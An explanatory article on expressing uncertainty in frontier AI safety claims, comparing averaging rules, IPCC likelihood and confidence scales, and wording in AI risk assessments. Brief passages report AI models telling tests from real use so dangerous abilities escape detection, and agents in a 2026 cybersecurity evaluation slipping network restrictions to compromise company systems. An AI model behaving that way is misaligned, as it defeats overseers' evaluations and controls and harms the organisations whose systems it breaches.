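# Calibrated confidence language and imprecise probabilities for frontier AI safety claims

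## Safety claims and the limits of a single probability

Calibrated confidence language and imprecise probabilities are ways of stating how sure someone is when the evidence does not justify a single number. Calibrated language uses words such as "likely" or "high confidence" with meanings set in advance by a published scale, though "calibrated" here does not imply that past statements in those words proved accurate. An imprecise probability is a range or set of probabilities instead of a single one. Climate scientists have used such methods for decades. Developers, governments and scientific panels now need something similar for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, because they have to judge whether a new system is safe before anyone has much experience of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the wider problem an "evidence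 dilemma", because policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for firm data.

### Claims, cases and thresholds

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system, used in a specified way, keeps a specified harm below a specified level. A developer can defend such a claim with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is safe. Even then, the evidence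 rarely proves a claim with certainty, since later findings can override it. In the paper's sample case, the developer must show that the probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 10⁻⁷ per year.

That objective is a risk threshold, the level of risk above which nobody should release or use a system. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects precedents from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

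AI companies have mostly set capability thresholds instead, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies rely mainly on these and use risk thresholds to help set them, because estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to base decisions on alone. Two years later, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capability was still being used as a proxy for risk. They object that this proxy captures the possibility of harm but often neglects outside circumstances that the actual level of risk depends on, such as who the attackers are.

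### The release example

Suppose a company has finished training a model and must decide whether to sell access to it through its own interface, with safeguards switched on. A catastrophe here means an event in which the model's help leads to 1,000 or more deaths. The safety claim is that, if the model is released this way, the yearly probability of catastrophe would stay below the company's risk threshold of 0.001. (All the figures are invented, and the threshold is far laxer than the one in Buhl and colleagues' sample.) Three teams have each built a risk model, an account of how the system's abilities could lead to a catastrophe.

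| Risk model | How the team reaches its estimate | Yearly probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A | Extrapolates from recorded misuse of earlier systems | 0.0002 |
| B | Splits an attack into steps and multiplies the estimated probabilities of the steps | 0.0008 |
| C | Uses the same steps, but assumes that tests understate the system's abilities and that safeguards fail together | 0.005 |

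All three models are defensible, including Model C, whose assumptions may look overly pessimistic. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

The board wants one number. The obvious way to get it is the arithmetic mean:

(0.0002 + 0.0008 + 0.005) / 3 = 0.002

That is twice the threshold, and the company should hold the model back. The geometric mean, the cube root of the product, gives a different answer:

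(0.0002 × 0.0008 × 0.005)^(1/3) ≈ 0.00093

The geometric mean is just under the threshold, so the release can go ahead. Neither calculation contains a mistake. The arithmetic mean is the correct probability if exactly one of the models is right and each has a one-in-three chance of being the right one. Model C then contributes five-sixths of the total. The geometric mean suits someone who treats the three figures as noisy estimates of the same quantity, with errors that multiply rather than add. In the geometric mean, model C, at five times the threshold, exactly cancels model A, at a fifth of it, so model B determines which side of the threshold the result falls on.

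The result also depends on the weights. If A and B split the remaining weight equally, the arithmetic mean passes the threshold once C has more than one-ninth of the total weight, while the geometric mean passes it only once C has about 36 percent. A reader who sees only "0.002" or only "0.00093" cannot tell that the choice of averaging rule determined the decision.

Real surveys show the same sensitivity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty in a chain of conditional probabilities spans several orders of magnitude. His best estimate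 of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 percent, but he prefers to show the whole distribution.

### Three questions behind one number

People who ask how safe the system is may want to know how probable the harm is, how probable it is that the safety claim is true, or how good the evidence is for either answer. The first two questions have different answers even in this small example. If each risk model has a weight of one-third, the probability of catastrophe is 0.002 per year, twice what the company allows. But the yearly probability is under the threshold in two of the three models, so with the same weights the safety claim has a two-thirds chance of being true. It would therefore be correct to say both that the system is probably within its safety limit and that its expected risk is double the limit.

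A reader cannot tell from either figure how much evidence supports it. The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this with coins in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). A fair coin has a 50 percent probability of landing heads. So does a coin that someone suspects is biased, without knowing toward which side. So does an unknown process whose outcomes someone has sorted into two groups, arbitrarily labelling one "heads". The probability is the same in all three cases, though knowledge ranges from nearly complete to nearly nil. Alexander does not see this as a defect, because anyone who wants to know how much evidence lies behind a probability can ask. That works in conversation, but a regulator reading a forty-page release document can get an answer only if the company is willing to give one and somebody kept a record of the reasons.

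An interval reported with a probability does not necessarily show how well supported that probability is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The panel's mean probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years was 21.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. This interval concerns the panel's average opinion, and could be narrow even if every expert were guessing. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies.

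### Deep uncertainty

More testing would reduce only some kinds of uncertainty. If everyone accepted model B and its inputs, they still could not predict whether a catastrophe would happen next year, but the figure 0.0008 would fully describe that chance variation. If the teams agreed on model B's steps but had only forty trials from which to estimate how often an attacker gets past the safeguards, another thousand trials would narrow the estimate. The dispute over B and C is about whether the tests measure the system's real abilities at all, and more runs of the same tests will not resolve it.

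In deep uncertainty, experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the possible outcomes. Disaster Risk Gateway's *(Deep) Uncertainty* uses a definition from a 2019 handbook that also includes disagreement over how much the various outcomes matter. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel say that probabilities cannot be used to treat uncertainty about a model's structure, or cases where experts cannot agree on the probabilities. They consider these kinds of uncertainty more important and the hardest to handle, and quote the analyst Edward Quade, who called chance variation "among the least of our worries".

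A board can treat disagreement between rival models with probabilities by assigning each model a weight, as in the release example, where the weights were equal. But no evidence favours a weight of one-third on model C over a weight of one-tenth, and the arithmetic mean is above the threshold with the first weight and below it with the second.

### Whether such probabilities should inform policy

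Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore estimates of the probability of human extinction through AI because they depend so heavily on choices that nobody can defend. They start from the premise that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting open releases of AI models, owes them reasons that they could not reasonably reject. A forecaster whose probability drives the policy must therefore be able to explain that probability.

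Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability estimate. Induction requires a reference class, a set of similar past events. Car insurers have one, and a different choice of past data might shift their estimates by 20 percent. For extinction through AI, the proposed classes include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, which provide no evidence about whether people would lose control of a superintelligent system. Deduction requires a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from very large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls with size, but no such model covers technological progress and governance. The third way is subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor think only lets forecasters avoid giving the reasons that induction and deduction fail to supply.

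The spread of expert judgments supports the case against relying on a single probability. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, with a median of 3 percent. The median among superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, was 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either group's forecasts.

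Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how hard it is to tell from a track record which forecaster to believe. One forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event, while another knows it too but never reports less than 1 percent. The second exaggerates tail risks, perhaps ten-thousandfold, but this affects only about one forecast in a hundred and worsens the score only slightly each time. To be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster scores better, one would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, which averages squared errors. These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different sets of questions, and chance differences between the sets outweigh the difference in skill. If they answered identical questions, something like a hundred thousand forecasts would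 be enough, which is still more than any real track record contains.

*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the tournament's first 38 resolved questions, supports this, since it found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and views on long-run risk. The same review counts against another of Narayanan and Kapoor's premises. They doubt that pooling forecasts makes them more accurate, since forecasters may share a bias, and they suspect that this bias raises risk estimates because people who worry about AI are drawn to the field. On the short-run questions, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasters were, and participants had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July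 2025, when it did so. But underestimating progress does not imply underestimating risk, so the suspicion about extinction forecasts could still be right.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. They do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers.

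The standard reply is that anyone who has to decide needs a judgment of probability. Suppose a year of release brings a benefit B, a catastrophe does harm L in the same units, and p is the yearly probability of catastrophe. By expected value, release is worthwhile only if p × L is less than B, so p must be less than B/L. Anyone who decides whether to release the model therefore acts as if p were below or above that ratio. If a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as a year of release is good, the threshold is 0.001. Koessler and colleagues write that companies making such choices "necessarily accept some level of risk". Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a probability judgment when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. Alexander adds that the alternative to a number is usually a vaguer word. "Unlikely" can cover both 5 percent and 25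 percent, which may call for different decisions, and he cites evidence that the extra digits in good forecasters' estimates are informative.

The reply is sound, but it gives only a bound on the probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly examines the maximum probability of doom that a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth. In the release example, the company could decide to go ahead whether it believed the probability was 0.0002 or 0.00093. The decision may not reveal any belief about the probability if the company releases because a rival has just done so.

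Narayanan and Kapoor's objection succeeds against the board's single number. If a regulator blocked the release because of the 0.002 estimate, the company could ask why the regulator had not used the geometric mean, and no finding about the system would answer that question. But the same objection also rules out using the geometric mean, 0.00093, to tell the public that the release is safe. Much then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want restrictions, whereas in a safety case the developer bears it. Their advice to choose policies that suit the whole range of estimates does not settle the matter either, because the range here runs from a fifth of the threshold to five times it. A smaller trial release might be acceptable under all three models, if the company has that option. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also strongest for extinction,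 which has no precedent, and weaker for harms such as cyberattacks, of which there are records.

The board needs to learn that two of the three models fall below the threshold and one falls far above it, and how well the evidence supports each. Ziosi and colleagues note that established risk-management standards do not require a single value and that scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

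The three main alternatives to a point probability are fixed vocabularies, imprecise probabilities and confidence grades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses one set of words for how probable an outcome is and another for how well evidence and expert agreement support a finding. A probability interval gives a lower and an upper bound, and a credal set contains every probability distribution consistent with the evidence. Confidence grades rate how well the evidence supports a claim in a safety case, for example as low, medium or high.

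## The IPCC's likelihood and confidence scales

IPCC authors still follow wording rules from 2010. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) uses "likelihood" for the scale of probability and "confidence" for the scale of support behind a finding.

### The two scales

Each likelihood term stands for a range of probabilities. Authors can obtain the probability from statistical analysis, model results or a formal survey of experts.

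| Likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | above 50% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The three terms with an asterisk come from the previous assessment, and authors may add them to the main seven where appropriate. The boundaries are "fuzzy", so an estimate of 65 percent does not strictly rule out "likely". Authors who know enough to give a narrower range, such as 90 to 95 percent, should preferably print the numbers instead of the word. They should not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know.

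The confidence scale has no numbers. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of high-quality work give consistent results. Authors then rate agreement as low, medium or high, and use both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula for choosing the level, so two teams with the same pair of ratings may choose different levels. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against interpreting confidence as a probability or confusing it with the "confidence" of a statistical confidence interval.

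### From the literature to the wording

An author team should decide how to handle differing views before a dispute comes up. Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, so Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each member write down an assessment before the discussion starts. The team then rates evidence and agreement. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, it publishes only those two ratings. If evidence is robust and agreement is high, it gives a confidence level or a likelihood. If only one of the two is at the top of its scale, the team gives a confidence level or a likelihood when it can, and otherwise publishes only the ratings. No explicit rule covers the combinations in between, such as medium evidence with medium agreement.

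The choice between confidence and likelihood depends on how precisely the team can describe the quantity in question.

| What the team can establish | Wording |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or its causes are poorly known or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement ratings only |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise the ratings |
| An order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise the ratings |
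| A range | Likelihood or probability of the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or outcome | Likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| A full probability distribution, or a set of them | The distribution or its percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high |

A chapter's writing team may state a finding as plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming. Whatever wording it uses, the team must include a "traceable account" in the chapter explaining how it judged the evidence and agreement.

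The physical-science report of 2021 contains a finding close to that upper limit, that it is "virtually certain" the land surface will continue to warm more than the ocean surface. In *Uncertainty*, O'Reilly (2022) describes a German delegate asking why the report's authors had not simply stated this as a fact. They replied that natural variability can be high in the near term, or at low levels of global warming, and can temporarily mask the warming. They therefore chose the strongest likelihood term. They did not need to add a confidence level, because a likelihood term implies high or very high confidence unless otherwise indicated, as the IPCC's *Technical Summary* for the fifth assessment explains.

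Other findings in the 2021 report have only a confidence level. The IPCC's *Changes to the underlying scientific-technical assessment* (2021) lists two. It assigns medium confidence to the finding that global surface temperature was last sustained at 2.5°C or more above its 1850–1900 level more than three million years ago, and low confidence to long-term trends in the frequency of tropical cyclones of all strengths. Low confidence here means that the evidence for such trends is weak, not that they are improbable.

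### Overlapping bands

"Likely" means a probability of 66 to 100 percent, so it includes all of "very likely" and "virtually certain". It therefore tells the reader only a lower bound. "Unlikely" gives only an upper bound, and applies equally to a probability of 30 percent and to one in a million.

Readers cannot tell from "likely" alone whether a team has ruled out probabilities above 90 percent. Authors should choose the wording that conveys the most information, so readers might infer that the probability is below 90 percent, since otherwise the team would have written "very likely". But a team that can place a probability between 70 and 75 percent and a team that can only place it between 70 and 97 percent must both write "likely", because it is the narrowest term that contains either range. Separate bands, with "likely" ending at 90 percent, would describe the first team's result better,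 but no single term would cover the second team's range. The overlap therefore helps authors whose knowledge is imprecise, but gives readers less information.

Two findings can also each be "likely" even though it is not likely that both are true. The probability that both are true could be as low as 44 percent if the findings are independent, and as low as 32 percent if they are not. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) includes this problem in its list of known weaknesses, citing earlier work on the joint uncertainty of related findings.

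### How the scales arose and changed

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to limit it. O'Reilly recounts that only the physical scientists used uncertainty language in the first assessment, mostly numerical probabilities familiar to modellers. The impacts group added qualitative confidence statements in the second assessment. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote the first common guidance in 2000, for the third assessment. The group on limiting climate change did not adopt it, and the other two adapted it chapter by chapter. A new note in 2005 brought in all three groups and let each choose among several approaches.

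In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC's procedures, recommended that every working group rate evidence and agreement, as the group on limiting climate change already did. The co-chairs of the three working groups convened a meeting that July to prepare new guidance. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), they wanted to distinguish the scales more clearly and have the groups use them more consistently. The resulting note also kept the likelihood scale, because ratings of evidence and agreement do not indicate how probable an outcome is.

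The sixth assessment used the 2010 note again. Janzwood points out in *Confident, likely, or both* that the IPCC left the note unchanged despite criticism that authors had applied it inconsistently. In 2017, members of the team that wrote the note proposed replacing its five confidence levels with five unranked categories of scientific understanding: limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust. The sixth assessment borrowed a diagram from their proposal but kept the old levels.

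The seventh assessment, now in preparation, has so far kept the same scales. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a paper for a February workshop that the panel has not endorsed, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. It suggests supplementary guidance that draws on GRADE, a system for judging bodies of evidence that is best known from medicine. GRADE typically considers five possible weaknesses: bias within studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision, and selective publication. Miersch and colleagues (2026) find that confidence statements often rest on expert judgment that nobody else could replicate, so in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* they propose a framework for policy research based on systematic reviews. A wholesale revision of the scales would now come late for the assessment's authors.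 The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft of the physical-science report for August to October, although Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that in early December governments had still not agreed when to publish the assessment.

### The scales in use

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted 1,979 confidence terms and 1,212 likelihood terms in the physical-science report of the fifth assessment. In the summary for policymakers, 59 percent of the confidence terms were in the low-to-medium range, and 58 percent of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The extreme categories, such as "very high" confidence or "virtually certain", never exceeded 8 percent in the summaries or the main text of the chapters. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative", given how strongly scientists agree that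 people are changing the climate.

The count is weaker evidence of excessive caution than it appears. It gives a regional rainfall projection the same weight as a finding about the whole planet, and it leaves out everything the authors stated as fact, including their firmest conclusions. The word "likely" also doesn't always signal doubt. Authors can use the same probability distribution for a temperature to report a wide range as "very likely" or a narrower one as "likely".

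Politics may be another source of caution. Scientists draft the summary for policymakers, but government delegates must approve it line by line. O'Reilly follows the online meeting of July and August 2021 through the reports of the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*. The Saudi delegation objected to the statement that human influence had "unequivocally" warmed the climate system. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a co-chair of the working group, answered that this was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed with her. The delegation eventually accepted a version that referred to the "atmosphere, ocean, and land" instead of the climate system.

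In another exchange, the same delegation preferred "main" to "dominant" because "dominant" was not a calibrated term. It also said, incorrectly, that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely" rather than "very likely". On the IPCC's published scale, "likely" begins at 66 percent, and the term for anything above 50 percent is "more likely than not". Germany, by contrast, argued several times that statements of fact needed no calibrated term.

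O'Reilly concludes that the Saudi delegation demanded quantification to slow the meeting and cast doubt on findings. The meeting reports show what the delegates argued, but their motives are inferred. The effect on authors is better documented. Authors told Janzwood in interviews that they anticipated these disputes, and some statements stay in the long chapters and out of the summary because nobody wants to defend them in the plenary. Counting the terms in a finished summary cannot reveal these omissions.

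### Very small probabilities

The three estimates in the release example, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.5 percent per year, are all "exceptionally unlikely", although model C's is five times the threshold of 0.1 percent. The two averages, 0.2 and 0.093 percent, are on opposite sides of the threshold but in the same band, so the board cannot tell from the term whether the risk exceeds the threshold. The top of the band, 1 percent, is 100,000 times the objective of 10⁻⁷ per year in Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case.

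The likelihood term also depends on the time period. If model C is right and the annual risk stays constant, the probability of at least one catastrophe is about 1.5 percent over three years and 4.9 percent over ten. The same release is "exceptionally unlikely" to cause a catastrophe within one year but only "extremely unlikely" to do so within ten.

Applying the likelihood terms to each step of an attack would not help either. Suppose an attack involving model B has four steps, and the model's team calls each one "unlikely", given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The probability of the whole chain could then range from zero to 0.33⁴, or about 1.2 percent, which is twelve times the threshold.

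The confidence scale gives the board more useful information, but only if the company rates the right statement. All three models imply that the yearly probability is below 1 percent, so agreement on that statement is high. The evidence for it is less than robust, partly because models B and C share the same steps and are not independent. Under the 2010 rules, the company could still assign a confidence level or a likelihood if it judged that possible. The safety claim is that the probability is below 0.1 percent, and the teams disagree about it. If the company also judges the evidence for this claim limited, it should publish only "limited evidence, low agreement". The rules allow the company to rate either statement, and a company that wants to reassure the public will prefer the first.

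Under a looser reading of the rules, the company could make the even more reassuring announcement that the release is "likely" to meet its threshold, and leave out the expected risk. With equal weights on the models, the safety claim has a two-thirds chance of being true, which just qualifies as "likely". A strict reader would object that likelihood terms should be used only with high confidence, which arbitrary weights cannot justify.

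Climate scientists have faced a similar difficulty. The fourth assessment left out rapid changes in the flow of ice sheets, though it noted the omission. O'Reilly observes that levees built for the middle of the projected range of sea-level rise differ greatly from those built for its upper end. Mastrandrea and colleagues urged authors to report on the tails of distributions, with numbers where possible, because an improbable outcome can matter a great deal if it is severe or irreversible. But they added no term for probabilities below 1 percent.

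One remedy is to add such terms. A new term for 0 to 0.1 percent would cover models A and B but exclude model C, which would at least make the disagreement visible. The sample objective of 10⁻⁷ would need five new terms if each covered a further factor of ten. Readers would have to learn them all, and there is evidence that people interpret likelihood words differently depending on how severe the outcome is. More terms also would not establish how low the risk is. To use the new term without qualification, the company would need high confidence that the risk is below one in a thousand, which the teams dispute.

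Numbers work better here. If the company reports "between 0.02 and 0.5 percent per year, across three risk models", the board can see that the estimates lie on both sides of the threshold and how far the highest one exceeds it. This also follows the 2010 advice to prefer a numerical range when there is enough information. The company would have to explain that these are the lowest and highest of three estimates, since a reader could easily mistake them for firm limits on the true risk.

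### How confidence bears on likelihood

The 2010 guidance does not specify exactly how a level of confidence should affect a reader's interpretation of a likelihood. Authors may omit the confidence level when it is high or very high, which suggests that they can publish a likelihood with lower confidence if they state that level. Yet the guidance also specifies that confidence should be high or very high when authors assign a likelihood to an event.

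Suppose the company nevertheless writes that a catastrophe is "exceptionally unlikely (medium confidence)". The board might conclude that the true probability could well exceed 1 percent, but it would not know how far to widen the range. It might instead keep the range and expect further research to move it. Or it might think the range has perhaps an even chance of being right, although Mastrandrea and colleagues rule out reading confidence as a probability.

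The IPCC also applies the word "confidence" to different kinds of statement. In the finding about temperatures three million years ago, it applies to a statement about the climate, but when it follows a likelihood term, it seems to apply to a statement about probability. Janzwood reports criticism that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. Harris, in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, agrees that the relationship between the two scales is unsettled, but doubts that the IPCC could coherently apply a formal model that other philosophers have proposed for linking them.

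The IPCC guidance has no rule for weighing a lower probability against better support, which matters when a decision-maker has to compare options. Suppose a company can choose between two sets of safeguards. Its analysts call a catastrophe "exceptionally unlikely" with medium confidence under the first set, and "very unlikely" with high confidence under the second. The first set has the lower stated probability, but the judgment about the second is better supported.

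## Uncertainty wording in international and government AI assessments

The main international assessments of AI risk mostly use ordinary English and do not follow the IPCC's wording rules. They deal with uncertainty by naming gaps in the evidence, reporting that experts disagree, or adding forecasts and scenarios. British intelligence analysts, by contrast, use a fixed scale of probability words when they publish judgments about AI and cyberattacks.

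### The International AI Safety Reports

World leaders initiated the *International AI Safety Report* series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the first edition, Bengio (2025) presented the work of 96 experts, who acknowledged that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major". In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues write that governments wanted to understand the risks clearly so that institutions could act in proportion to their severity and likelihood.

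Yet the introduction to the second edition sets out no scale for likelihood or confidence, and instead commits to identifying evidence gaps where uncertainty is high. The second edition also adds forecasts of AI capabilities, prepared with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four scenarios for progress up to 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which range from stagnation to acceleration.

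The introduction loosely grades the evidence. It describes the evidence on some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, as "robust", and explains that for others, researchers rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. This resembles the IPCC's evidence rating, but it applies to broad groups of risks rather than single findings, and nobody has defined "robust".

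### The UN panel

The United Nations General Assembly established a standing scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, which also defines no scale for expressing uncertainty. The closest it comes is a list of seven example areas in which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions". These are AI's effect on economy-wide productivity, its effect on jobs, misuse of chemical and biological technologies by non-state groups, environmental harm, the global supply chain, the effectiveness of governance measures, and effects on individuals and societies.

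The list shows where the panel lacks confidence, but not whether it has medium or very high confidence in everything else. The disclaimer makes this harder to judge, because the members affirm only a "broad consensus" and none of them has to endorse every point. Readers cannot distinguish a finding that all 40 members accept from one that a dozen of them doubt. The IPCC's agreement rating is meant to show a related difference, though it concerns agreement across the scientific literature and among experts, not a vote among the authors.

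The panel includes numerical estimates where other researchers have published them. Its section on the economy reports conservative estimates that AI will add under 1 percent to total factor productivity over ten years, intermediate estimates that it will raise gross domestic product by 5 to 7 percent, and a full-automation scenario in which output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel also cites a survey in which most of the disagreement about economic effects remained even when experts assumed the same pace of AI progress, a pattern that a single likelihood word could not convey.

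The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, followed in September. It concerns an incident between May and July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that the panel does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

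That clarification is useful because readers can easily mistake a missing estimate for a low one. But the same press release states without qualification that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Under the IPCC's rules, the panel would have had to decide whether this was an established fact or a judgment that needed a confidence level.

### Four sentences against a fixed scale

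Bengio and colleagues write that between now and 2030 it is "plausible" that AI progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. These three outcomes cover nearly every possibility, so a policymaker learns almost nothing about which to prepare for. If they had used the IPCC's likelihood terms, their three probabilities would have had to add up to about 100 percent. They could have called at most one outcome "likely", and they could not have called all three "unlikely", because that term means at most 33 percent and three such probabilities add up to at most 99. If they had decided that they could not rank the outcomes, the IPCC's rules would have had them rate the evidence and agreement instead, and the reader would at least know that "plausible" was not a probability estimate.

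The same authors expect that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". For the IPCC, "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent, but nobody could attach that number to this sentence, because it has no date and people could disagree about whether the range of tasks was wide. To use the IPCC scale, the authors would have needed to choose a date and a measure. They come much closer when they write that adoption of AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely" remains below 10 percent. That quantity is defined and the uncertainty comes from missing data, so a calibrated "likely" would fit with little change.

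In its preliminary report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI discusses AI companies that use AI to write most of their new code. It writes that some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which "also increases the likelihood of loss of control". This wording gives the direction of the change but not the starting probability. A rise from one in a million to two in a million and a rise from 10 to 20 percent would both fit it, though governments would respond to them very differently. Under the IPCC's guidance, authors who know the direction of a change but not its size should give a confidence level if they can. If the panel had done this, it would have had to say how far it relied on those forecasters.

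In its September brief, the UN's AI panel writes that some experts consider outcomes such as human extinction "plausible" while others dismiss them as "highly unlikely" (quoted in Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*). The panel adds that "no reliable estimate" of their likelihood is available. The two descriptions are compatible, even though the passage reads as a report of disagreement, because someone who puts the probability of extinction at 3 percent could sincerely use both.

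A fixed scale would show whether AI experts and superforecasters disagree, but only if its bands were narrow enough. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Both forecasts fall within the IPCC's "extremely unlikely", so the term would make the two groups appear to agree, although one estimate is about eight times the other.

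Assessors also have to agree on the event before they choose a term. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and they wrote in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. The UN panel defines it as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The second definition is easier to meet, because people might regain control of a system that they could not reliably stop. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first group and co-chairs the second. If both groups used the same scale and chose different terms for loss of control, the difference might come entirely from the definitions.

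### The British yardstick

British intelligence analysts use the probability yardstick, a scale maintained by the government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. The table shows the yardstick beside the IPCC terms closest in wording or meaning.

| UK term | UK probability | Closest IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Extremely unlikely, 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
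| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Virtually certain, 99–100% |

Gaps of about five percentage points separate the British bands, so a British "likely" has an upper bound as well as a lower one. The gaps keep neighbouring terms distinct but leave about 30 points of the scale without a label. An analyst whose estimate is 52 percent must move it into the band above or below, or print the number. No single British term covers a range of 30 to 70 percent, though the IPCC's "about as likely as not" comes close.

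The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, prints the yardstick with its assessments of AI. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It saw a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states had enough malware to train a model to write new malware that evades detection. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks "unlikely" before 2027.

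Most of these judgments include a deadline and a probability, which "will likely automate" lacks, but they are still hard to check. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that no human directed the agents' individual steps in the 2026 incident. The NCSC's analysts could still reasonably ask whether an evaluation that went wrong counts as an advanced end-to-end attack. Even if it does, it would not prove them wrong, because "unlikely" on the yardstick means 25 to 35 percent, and events with that probability should happen about three times in ten. Only a long series of such judgments could show whether the analysts use the word accurately.

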